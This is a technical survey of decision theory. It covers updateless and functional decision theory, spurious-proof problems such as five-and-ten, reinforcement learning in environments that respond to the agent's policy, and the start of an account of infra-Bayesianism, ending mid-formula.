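In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) devised the clearest test of whether a theory is updateless. Omega, a predictor that never lies, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would pay it $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. You will never meet Omega again, and paying will do no good.

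| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Policy of refusing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100. EDT and CDT both condition on tails, which excludes the heads outcome, so both refuse to pay. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* calls timeless decision theory's answer seemingly undefined. But if an agent following that theory conditions on tails first, the $10,000 drops out of her calculation too, and she has no reason to pay.

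Dai's agent pays. Dai wrote the problem as a short program in which the agent starts with $100 and heads and tails are swapped. In one branch, the program calls S and takes away $100 if S returns "give". In the other, it calls a predictor, which predicts what S would have returned in the first branch and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give". One output of S therefore affects both branches. With a perfect predictor, "give" is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050 and refusing is worth $100, a difference of $4,950 again. Paying is the better output whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.505.

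A card game may persuade readers who find this absurd. In Demski and Garrabrant (2019), *Embedded Agency*, Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card and shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she loses $1 whenever she draws one. That policy costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing her card costs 25 cents, because p is then always one half. Demski and Garrabrant regard the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, since Alice gives up 25 cents when she hides a low card, but the same policy would have saved her 75 cents if the card had been high. People do something similar when they keep quiet about an innocent fact so that their silence won't give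 them away on another day.

The updateless answer depends on the probabilities the agent had at the start, which may be hard to specify. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent starts with probability p of meeting No-mega and 1 − p of meeting Omega, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p. She should pay only if p is below about 0.33, and she must use her starting value of p even after she meets Omega.

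A deeper difficulty, raised by Demski and Garrabrant, is that the theory makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation she might face, whereas a realistic agent thinks of new possibilities as she goes along. Learning a mathematical fact causes the same problem. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a version of the mugging in which the agent knows the value of a bit but the predictor does not. She ought to give up $5 when the bit is 0, so that the predictor rewards her when it is 1. An ordinary updateless agent would go back to the probabilities she had before she knew the bit. Garrabrant's agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes, and he knows of no suitable earlier state for her to return to.

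### An agent that searches for proofs

Dai left the "mathematical intuition" unspecified. In 2011 the programmer Vladimir Slepnev used formal proof for this part, for a world that the agent knows completely. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of this procedure. The agent has the source code of the world program E and of her own program A. She also has a list of possible outcomes, sorted from best to worst, and a way to find out whether a given sentence has a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. She takes the outcomes in order and, for each policy, checks whether PA proves "if A returns this policy, then E returns this outcome". She adopts the first policy for which it does.

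In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the procedure runs as follows:

1. **$1,001,000.** She would need a proof that one of her options leads to this outcome. If A returns "both", the predictor's copy of A has returned "both" too and the box is empty, so two-boxing does not lead there. One-boxing brings at most $1,000,000. She finds no proof.
2. **$1,000,000.** If A returns "one box", so does the predictor's copy, and the box is full. PA can prove this by tracing the code, so she takes one box.

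The main attraction of the approach is that nobody has to tell the agent where in the world her copies are, because a proof about E has to cover every place where E runs A or something equivalent to it.

The procedure has serious drawbacks. No real computer can always tell whether a proof exists, though Soares and Fallenstein only want to define the best choice, not write a practical program. The procedure also fails if outcomes are uncertain and nothing definite can be proved about them. And the agent's skill at prediction can work against her. In a game that Slepnev invented, a human and the agent each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each receives the number of dollars they wrote if the two numbers add up to 10 or less. The human reasons that the agent will foresee whatever he writes, so he writes 9, and the agent foresees this and writes 1.

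### The five-and-ten problem

A more basic fault appears in a problem with no predictor at all. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. The world program U returns 5 if the agent's program A returns 5, and 10 if A returns 10. Demski and Garrabrant give A this procedure:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns 5, then U returns x, and if A returns 10, then U returns y".
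2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

It looks as if A must take the $10. With enough time to search, it takes the $5.

The reason is that, in logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. When p is false, the sentence is true whatever q is. Let L be the sentence "if A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0".

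1. Suppose L has a proof. Then A finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and returns 5.
2. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of L true.
3. A does not return 10, so the second half of L has a false "if" clause and is also true.
4. So if L is provable, L is true. PA can prove this, because the steps above only trace what two short programs do.
5. Löb's theorem states that whenever PA can prove "if L is provable, then L is true", PA can prove L itself.
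6. L is therefore provable. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

L is true, so PA has not proved a falsehood. But the second half of L is true only because A never takes the $10, and A leaves the $10 because of the proof. More time to think would not help A, since the proof is valid.

Demski and Garrabrant concede that they biased the example by making $10 the default and $5 the response to a proof. An agent that looked at short proofs first and compared whatever it found would take the $10 here. But relying on short proofs is not always safe. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent that checks a proof supplied by another program and acts on it if it is valid. By the same use of Löb's theorem, the other program can supply a valid proof that makes the agent choose $5 over $10. If the branch of the world program that leads to $10 also contains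 a long calculation, a genuine proof has to include that calculation, while the spurious proof can omit it and may well be shorter. An agent that trusts every valid proof can therefore do almost anything, depending on which one it encounters first.

### Attempts at repair

Nesov's repair is called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing her options, the agent checks for each act whether PA proves that she will not perform it. If she finds such a proof, she performs the act at once. PA proves only true statements, so no such proof can exist. Without one, she cannot derive arbitrary consequences from the false supposition that she performs the act.

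Soares and Fallenstein's procedure gets the same protection from its search order. Suppose PA proved that the agent will not choose a certain policy. PA would then also prove that if she chooses it, she gets the best outcome on the list, since a false "if" clause implies anything. The agent checks the best outcome first, so she would choose a policy that PA had ruled out, which is impossible. Benson-Tilsen (2014) proves a related result in *UDT with Known Search Order*. If agents of this simple kind know in advance only the list of acts and the list of outcomes, they can be sure of the best result only by testing every act with a utility at least as high as any possible outcome before they test any lower utility.

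Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to be sabotaging her own self-knowledge, and that she might delete the rule if she could edit her code. The rule also protects only an agent who is evaluating herself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low" when "High", "Medium" and "Low" would earn 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program does not return "Medium", so PA also proves that "Medium" would earn 3, and the procedure may pick "Medium" as the program's best option.

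No agent can be sure that her hardware will work, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this uncertainty is not an adequate remedy. In their example, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. She almost always takes the $1, and she takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray disturbs her brain, in which case she needs a $1,000 check-up. If she goes by conditional probabilities, taking the $100 means a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1. By choosing this way, she maintains the correlation between taking the $100 and needing the check-up.

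The agent could instead force herself to try each act at random now and then and learn from the results. This solves the five-and-ten problem but not Newcomb's. Garrabrant considers an agent who gets a small reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one if a predictor, no more powerful than she is, expects her to take the $5. The predictor cannot foresee her random trials, so in those trials its forecast does not vary with what she does, and the $10 always looks better. She learns to take the $10 and loses the larger reward. Like the experiments that CDT calls for, random trials measure the effects of acts, not policies.

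### Supposing that a mathematical fact is false

These repairs address one symptom of a general problem. If a function returns "one box" on some input, it does so in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in every possible world. Yet an agent using FDT has to consider what would be true if the function returned "both" on that input. Philosophers call such a conditional a counterpossible, and they don't agree on which counterpossibles are true. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail in that case and what would happen to other algorithms, and they are not sure the questions are meaningful. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of an account of these conditionals the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Their formula works only if someone supplies the graph of dependences.

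To get around this problem, they consider having the agent ask what would happen if she ran a different function. But the predictor has modelled the function she actually runs, so she would still have to imagine it responding as if that function had behaved differently, which is the original problem.

Their main reply is that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even when it may be necessarily true, and people are fairly good at judging how others' expectations depend on their own choices. The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks, because a mathematician exploring an unproved conjecture does not know whether it is true, whereas a follower of FDT in Newcomb's problem is nearly certain that she will take one box and must still work out what would follow if she took both.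 The comparison with everyday judgment is better evidence that a workable method exists, but it does not show what the method is.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a case where a proof seems to give the wrong answer about what an act would earn, even though the proof is short and does not first show that the agent won't perform the act. Act 1 earns 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and act 2 earns 5. The agent performs act 1 only if PA proves that act 1 earns 10. Such a proof would yield a proof in PA of PA's own consistency, which Gödel showed is impossible if PA is consistent. The agent therefore takes act 2. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that if she performs act 1, PA is inconsistent and she earns 0. Yet PA is consistent, so it is natural to say that act 1 would have earned her 10.

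The recent paper *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls logical counterfactuals the "most problematic element" of FDT and avoids them by conditioning on the agent's act.

### Which processes run the same algorithm

FDT's recommendations also depend on whether the agent and some other system compute the same function. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise her own algorithm if someone had written it in another programming language or deliberately disguised it. Exact copies are the easy case, but an opponent may do what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, or may act on a rough model of her that does not include her algorithm. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that her control over similar agents should decrease as the logical correlation weakens, but they do not know how this would work.

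In a 2019 critique of FDT, the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical process computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours doesn't, and omits it wherever ours does. It might be computing a different function, or the same function in a notation where the minus sign marks positive numbers. Which of these is true depends on how people use the calculator, not on its physics.

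Proof search partly avoids the problem of deciding whether two computations run the same algorithm. An agent with the source code of the whole world can use Peano arithmetic to prove how the foreign calculator's display relates to ours without settling that question. Her choice depends on whether the predictor's output varies with hers, and a reliable translation between the two outputs is enough to establish this. But this only moves the difficulty, because "varies with hers" is again a claim about what would happen if her function had a different output. Nobody has the source code of the world, either, and for a human predictor who goes by hunches, it is hard to say what would count as a proof.

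### Giving up a sure gain

The most common complaint about FDT is that it gives bad advice. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that when both boxes are transparent, the rational choice is to take both, since this guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. He accepts that most people who irrationally take one box get $1 million and that most rational two-boxers do not.

MacAskill's best-known case has higher stakes. An agent must take either the left box, which is free, or the right box, which costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. The agent can see the bomb, and the predictor has left a note explaining her prediction. FDT recommends taking the left box and burning to death, because a policy of taking the left box saves $100 in all but one case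 in a trillion trillion.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept verdicts of this kind. In one of their examples, a blackmailer demands $1,000 and will otherwise cause $1,000,000 in damage. She starts the scheme only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. An agent whose policy is to pay always loses $1,000, while one whose policy is to refuse loses $900 on average. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even after the agent has received the blackmail letter and refusing will cost $1,000,000. At an error rate of 0.11%, the average loss from a policy of refusing is $1,100, and FDT recommends paying.

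Yudkowsky and Soares defend this with a case where many people have the opposite intuition. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she believes that he will pay her $1,000 once they arrive. She detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, he has nothing to gain by paying, so followers of EDT and CDT would not pay, and the driver leaves them behind. The case has the same structure as Transparent Newcomb, with the rescue in place of the million, yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to framing. Gratitude is a simpler explanation, as they partly acknowledge, because the driver has saved the man's life, whereas the agent owes the predictor nothing.

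Their second argument is that if it is rational to bind oneself in advance to take one box, as followers of CDT and EDT would, it is also rational to act as if one had. Schwarz agrees that one should take the chance to commit, but says that a person who does so turns her later self into an automaton that carries out a plan without deciding anything. On this view, we cannot infer from the value of the commitment what a person who is still free to decide should do. Philosophers were already debating before FDT whether an agent's inability to bind herself excuses a bad result. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) argues against the view that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

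A forum post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, keeps FDT's recommendations but explains them as cooperation with one's past self, which it treats as separate from decision theory. This makes paying Omega easier to accept, since people do keep promises that no longer benefit them. The explanation fits less well when no past self could have promised anything. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who works from an AI agent's original source code. A CDT agent who could rewrite herself would not protect herself against him, even before the blackmail, because she believes that rewriting herself would not affect the copy he already holds. An FDT agent would refuse to pay because she expects the copy to reason as she does, whether or not she had ever made a commitment.

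## The policy as an input to the environment: reinforcement learning with predictors

The theories discussed so far mostly assume that the agent already knows how her payoffs depend on her choice. Reinforcement learning studies agents that must learn this by acting and observing the rewards. Its standard model cannot represent a predictor who knows the agent's policy. Researchers have added one either by making the policy an input to the environment or by giving the agent beliefs about a world that includes her own policy.

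### An environment that responds only to acts

In the standard model, the agent repeatedly performs an act and the environment returns a percept, consisting of an observation and a reward. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each act after any history of acts and percepts. The environment ν gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of each percept e after any history h and latest act a. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the special case in which this probability depends only on the current state and the latest act.

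A standard environment ν(e | h, a) depends on the history and the action but not on the policy, so it cannot represent Aaronson's predictor, who fills the opaque box with probability p if the agent one-boxes with probability p. With this predictor, an agent who is certain to one-box always finds the million, while an agent who tosses a fair coin and happens to one-box finds it half the time. Both agents have the same history and take the same action, so a standard environment has to give them the same chance of finding the million.

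Other predictors do fit, such as one who extrapolates from the agent's earlier choices and so responds to the history. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that an ordinary MDP is enough if the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 with probability 0.99. But this model omits the whole argument for two-boxing, which is that the contents of the boxes were settled before the act.

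Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent for the standard model. It assigns a prior probability to every computable environment, with more for simpler ones, updates these probabilities as percepts arrive, and plans the acts with the highest expected reward. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) says that AIXI can interact with any computable environment, but these environments respond only to its acts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and does not believe that the game is simulating him. AIXI also cannot consider a world in which a predictor runs a copy of it, because it considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable.

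### Conditioning on an act or on a policy

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, treat the agent as part of the environment by adding a hidden state *s*, which contains facts about her that she does not know, such as what a predictor has found out. Her model μ assigns probabilities to the hidden states, to her own acts given the hidden state, and to percepts. It must assign every act a positive probability, or she could not condition on it.

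EDT then has two versions and CDT has one. They differ in how much weight she gives each hidden state when she predicts the next percept:

| Theory | Weight of hidden state s | What she treats as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | μ(s \| h, a) | The history and her next act |
| Policy-evidential | μ(s \| h, π) | The history and her whole policy from now on |
| Causal | μ(s \| h) | The history only |

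The value of a policy is the expected reward at the next step plus the value of what follows. Each theory recommends the best policy among those the agent will still want to follow at every later step.

The two evidential versions agree about one-step problems but can disagree about longer ones. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a parasite makes people sick and fond of cats. The agent has an even chance of being infected. She can see a doctor, who removes the parasite, but the visit lowers her reward by 4 units. If she skips the doctor, she may meet a kitten, and petting it adds 1 unit. Being sick subtracts 10. Infected people who meet a kitten pet it 80% of the time and healthy people 20%, so an evidential agent will not pet one.

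The action-evidential agent gets no evidence about the parasite from skipping the doctor. She values skipping at about −4.3, so she sees the doctor and loses 4 units instead. The policy-evidential agent also takes the fact that she would not pet a kitten if she met one as evidence that she doesn't have the parasite. She skips the doctor because she values doing so at about −3.5.

This result depends heavily on details of the model. The model has no variable for what she would do if she met a kitten, so conditioning on her policy means discarding the histories in which she breaks it. In the example, healthy people always meet a kitten and infected people meet one only 20% of the time, so infected people have fewer chances to break the policy. The example gives the intended values only because an agent who meets no kitten must still perform a meaningless second act, which matches the policy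 half the time. Without that act, skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would pay too. If the model instead had a variable for her disposition towards kittens, learning that she would not pet one would lower her probability of infection to 20%, and skipping the doctor would be worth −2.

Conditioning on a policy does not make an agent updateless either. With a 99% predictor, looking inside the opaque box and then taking only that box has a policy-evidential value of $990,000, the same as taking only that box without looking. But the agent would take both boxes once she had looked, so she avoids looking, as other followers of EDT do.

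CDT has only one version because intervening on the whole future policy leads to the same prediction of the next percept as intervening on the next act. This is compatible with MacDermott and colleagues' result that updateless CDT takes one box, because their graph has a node for the decision rule, with an arrow to the forecast. In Everitt and colleagues' model, setting a policy only means setting each of its acts in turn, and none of those acts affects an earlier forecast. The causal agent tries to influence a forecast that has not yet been made. If she can pay $300,000 before the forecast for a contract that fines her $2,000 for two-boxing, she signs it, takes one box and nets $700,000. Without the contract, she would expect $501,000.

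CDT's answer also depends on what the modeller puts in the hidden state. The modeller can merge all the hidden states into one and treat the contents of the box as a random percept without changing the probability of any history. Both evidential theories still recommend what they did before, but CDT now agrees with the action-evidential theory and recommends taking one box. Everitt and colleagues consider it an open question how a modeller should decide what belongs in the hidden state, and Savage's theory left much the same question open about states.

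### The policy as an argument

Bell and colleagues change the environment instead. Their motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose a company tests the car by choosing at random each day between a careful and an aggressive driving style. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same every day, and the careful days probably look better. But if the company then sells cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn this and cut them off. The trial didn't capture this because it measured the effect of acts, and results on the road also depend on the policy.

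Like an MDP, a Newcomblike decision process (NDP) has a set of states, a set of acts and a discount factor γ, which reduces the weight of later rewards. But its transition function T(s, a, π) and reward function R(s, a, s′, π), where s′ is the next state, also take the policy π as an argument. Both functions are defined even for acts that π never selects, so two-boxing has a defined reward under a policy of one-boxing.

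In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, the agent's probability of taking one box. One-boxing then pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5. The policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

| p | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The policy earns |
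|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing in every row, yet the best policy is to take one box every time. The two-boxer compares acts while holding the policy π constant, whereas the one-boxer compares policies.

An MDP in which one-boxing pays 10 and two-boxing pays 5 would give every policy the same earnings, 5 + 5p, although the rewards for the separate acts would be wrong. For Death in Damascus, an MDP cannot reproduce even the earnings. Let p be the probability that the man stays, and suppose that Death goes to Damascus with the same probability. Survival is worth 10 and fleeing is free. Staying pays 10(1 − p) and fleeing pays 10p, so the policy earns

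p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p = 20p(1 − p).

This is 0 if he is certain to stay or certain to flee, and reaches its maximum of 5 at p = 0.5. Every MDP has an optimal policy that does not randomise, but here the only optimal policy is to toss a fair coin.

The environment can also respond to what the agent would do in a state it never reaches, because π covers every state. An NDP can therefore express Transparent Newcomb. The states are "full" and "empty", and the chance of reaching "full" depends on what π does there. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly lets the environment simulate the agent. In one example, the environment simulates what the agent would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. The reward is 1 if the agent has just done the same thing and −1 otherwise, so the agent does well if it ignores its past rewards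 when choosing actions.

### What a learner converges to

Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the future reward from each act in each state. These estimates are called Q-values. The learner mostly chooses acts with high Q-values, occasionally tries others, and adjusts each estimate towards the rewards it receives. An ε-greedy learner explores with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the act with the highest Q-value. A softmax learner chooses each act with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where β is a temperature that usually falls over time. The lower the temperature, the more strongly the learner favours the act with the highest Q-value.

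Suppose such a learner starts Newcomb's problem at p = 0.5. It finds that one-boxing pays 5 on average and two-boxing pays 10, so it takes both boxes more often. At p = 0.1, the averages have fallen to 1 and 6, but two-boxing still looks better. The learner ends up at p = 0, earning 5 per round when it could have earned 10 by always one-boxing.

Bell and colleagues prove a general result that explains this. Assume that the learner becomes ever more likely to choose an act with a nearly maximal Q-value, and that its Q-values become accurate if its policy converges. Then any policy it converges to must be ratifiable in the states it keeps visiting, which means that every act the policy might select has the highest expected reward given that policy. Jeffrey needed a gap between deciding and acting to define ratifiability, and an NDP already has one because it treats the policy π and the act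 a as separate arguments. The only ratifiable policy is to two-box in Newcomb's problem and to toss a fair coin in Death in Damascus, where that policy is also optimal.

A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the acts it still takes are equally good. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, so a learner that gives up on two-boxing early can remain a one-boxer. But the condition can still exclude the best policy. Suppose one act pays 1 − 100(p − 0.5)² and the other pays −100(p − 0.5)², where p is the probability of taking the first act. The best policy has p = 0.505, but a learner cannot settle on it because the first act always looks better.

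These learners rely on Bellman's optimality equation, which fails in NDPs. The equation states that the value of a state under the best policy equals the value of the best act there, assuming the agent follows the best policy afterwards. In Newcomb's problem, the best policy earns 10, but two-boxing while the environment still responds to that policy would earn 15. An agent that changes its policy to collect the extra 5 loses the 10.

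### When learning does not settle

If T and R vary continuously with the policy, an NDP always has at least one ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues think continuity is realistic, because even a predictor with the agent's source code may have to estimate its act probabilities by running the code many times. Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose Death goes to Damascus if the agent's probability p of staying there is at least 0.5, and to Aleppo otherwise. Then fleeing is better when p is at least 0.5 and staying is better when p is lower, so no policy is ratifiable.

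Even when a ratifiable policy exists, a learner may be unable to reach it. An ε-greedy learner whose ε shrinks to zero cannot converge in Death in Damascus, because at any moment it strongly favours one city. It may spend half its days in each city over the long run, but Death responds to the learner's current policy. The learner therefore earns close to 0 per day, while choosing by coin toss would earn 5.

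Softmax learners can mix evenly, but Bell and colleagues construct a "Repellor Problem" in which they fail too. It has three acts, and the expected reward of act i is

π(aᵢ₊₁) + 4 × 13³ × π(aᵢ) × (π(a₁) − ¼)(π(a₂) − ¼)(π(a₃) − ¼),

where a₁ follows a₃, and the second term counts only if all three probabilities are at least ¼. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each act with probability 1/3. Near that policy, the second term is worth about five times an act's own probability. If one act becomes slightly more likely than the others, its reward rises and the learner chooses it still more often. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner that explores forever, with a temperature falling to zero and the same learning rate for every act, almost surely never converges here.

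They also simulated learners in an asymmetric Death in Damascus, where meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, with the softmax temperature at step n set to n^(−α). They did 20,000 runs for most values of α and 510,000 for each value they tested between 0.5 and 0.55. A run counted as a success if the Q-value for Aleppo ended at 5.5 or more. The learner succeeded reliably when the temperature fell slowly enough, and the success rate had a kink at α = 0.5.

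In a second experiment, the learner played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chose each act with the same probability as it did. The reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In five runs with a temperature of 1/log t at step t, the softmax learner's policy did not settle. In five more runs, an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01 kept switching between acts in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of learner converges. Convergence would not have helped in this game, because the only ratifiable policy is to mix evenly, which averages −3 per round and is the worst policy. Always playing rock would produce a draw every time.

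### Stable policies and optimal policies

Researchers on performative reinforcement learning study the same gap, usually without mentioning Newcomb's problem. In the cases they study, using a policy changes the environment, as when a recommendation system changes people's tastes. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it produces. This is essentially ratifiability. A policy is performatively optimal if it earns the most after accounting for its effect on the environment. In Bell and colleagues' Newcomb problem, two-boxing is performatively stable and one-boxing is performatively optimal.

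*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work for pursuing only stable policies and seeks an algorithm that reaches the optimal one. Mandal notes that algorithms guaranteed to reach the optimal policy need extra assumptions about how the environment responds.

Mandal shows how to recover stability when the environment responds discontinuously. The learner draws one of several policies at random for each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. In the discontinuous version of Death in Damascus, the learner could draw p = 0.5 and p = 0.499 equally often. Death then goes to each city half the time, so any fixed policy would earn 5 on average against him, only 0.005 more than the learner's 4.995.

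This does not always work in problems with several states, because a different policy would also visit different states. Mandal proves that a learner can always approach "local" stability, which weights each possible improvement by how often the current policies visit the state where it applies. "Global" stability instead weights each improvement by how often the alternative policy would visit that state. In one of Mandal's examples, local stability holds exactly, but every mixture of policies falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

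### Agents that predict their own acts

An NDP takes the policy as an input, but the learner has no beliefs about its policy. When p falls and the reward for every act falls with it, the learner lowers its Q-values but cannot represent the hypothesis that its own policy caused the drop. A modeller who knows the reward function can maximise 5 + 5p directly. Bell and colleagues suggest that a learner could estimate rewards as a function of the whole policy, though they do not know how practical this would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests agents that plan for the worst case in such problems.

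Another approach gives AIXI beliefs about its own policy. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain which policy it is running. It predicts its own future actions and chooses the action that looks best if those predictions are right. Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, but *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes some of their assumptions as unjustified and repairs the argument by adding random exploration.

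Self-AIXI keeps separate beliefs about its own policy, which it updates only on its acts, and about the environment, which it updates only on percepts. In Newcomb's problem, its act is therefore never evidence about what the opaque box contains. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, under one definition of its act values, as "a kind of one-step causal decision theorist".

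In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by contrast, the agent's joint beliefs are about whole "universes", each of which combines a policy for her with an environment. For Newcomb's problem with a 99% predictor, the agent might start with these probabilities for four universes:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Her policy is to take one box | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Her policy is to take both | 0.005 | 0.495 |

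If she supposes that she takes one box, she rules out the bottom row, and the probability of a full box becomes 0.495 ÷ 0.5 = 0.99, so she takes one box. An agent with separate beliefs would know only that each policy and each state of the box has probability one half. She would give each cell probability 0.25 and take both boxes. The paper measures the link between policy and environment by their mutual information, which is about 0.92 bits for the table and zero for separate beliefs.

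The agent can also learn that such a link exists. In the paper's repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player cares only about the current round and initially assigns probability α to the other player being an identical copy of her. Otherwise, she thinks the other player's policy is an independent draw from the same distribution as her own. In each round, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. With these payoffs, she should cooperate once she is more than 50% sure that she faces a copy. Two copies both defect at first, and each round in which their actions match makes them more confident that they are copies. Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far. The players switch to cooperation when α exceeds m/(1 + m). If α is 0.1, this happens once m drops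 below 1/9. If too many policies would defect forever, m never falls that far and the players keep defecting.

The paper proves that an agent's predictions converge to the truth if she gives the true universe positive probability from the start. This is hard to guarantee, because the true universe contains her, and her policy depends on which universes she considers. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* had already raised the idea of treating acts as random variables, like percepts. When Wyeth and Hutter applied it to AIXI, they found that the resulting agent is not computable and so lies outside its own set of hypotheses. Even in an environment where each percept copies the act before it, some sequences of acts prevent the agent from ever becoming permanently confident of the rule. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence. *Embedded Universal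 Predictive Intelligence* avoids the problem with reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs able to consult the same device.

These agents still condition on one act at a time, which can fail against a predictor who reads act probabilities. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly, at the usual stakes, against Aaronson's predictor. In each universe she considers, her probability p of one-boxing is fixed, and at first she thinks every value of p is equally likely. This is Jeffrey's urn again, so she takes one box in the first round. Her act and the contents of the box give her two more draws from the urn each round. After 499 rounds, conditioning on one act rather than the other changes her probability that the box is full by only 1/1001, which is below the 0.001 threshold for taking one box. She starts taking both boxes, and the predictor,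 who reads her actual policy, stops filling the opaque one.

She might avoid this if she also considered universes in which her act in each round is certain in advance, because an unexpected act would then still be strong evidence about the forecast. Conditioning on her whole policy would be more direct, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* does not pursue this option, which it describes as hard to formalise for sequences of decisions.

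## The policy written into the state, with a worst-case rule: infra-Bayesianism

The convergence proof in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* requires the agent to give the true universe positive probability from the start. She can hardly do this, because the universe is far larger than anything she can hold in mind. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents who cannot meet this condition. The entry *infra-Bayesianism* on nLab, an online mathematics wiki, calls their situation "nonrealizable", meaning that the true distribution may lie outside the agent's model class. The theory also represents a predictor in a new way, replacing one environment that responds to the agent's policy with a set of environments that respond only to her acts.

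### Hypotheses that leave things open

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over complete descriptions of the world. Suppose the world consists of two bits, and the agent has considered the worlds 00, 01 and 10 but not 11. If the true world is 11 and she sees that the first bit is 1, she becomes certain that the second bit is 0.

In its simplest form, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. For example, if the world is an endless string of bits, one hypothesis is that every bit in an odd position is 0. The set contains every distribution that gives this probability 1, whatever probabilities it assigns to the even bits. Any mixture of these distributions is also in the set. The agent can hold a true hypothesis like this even if the world is too complicated for her to describe, because the hypothesis leaves most of the world unspecified.

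She has no probabilities for the members of the set, a condition known as Knightian uncertainty, so she cannot average over them. Instead she judges each policy π by its worst case,

V(π) = min E[U | π, e],

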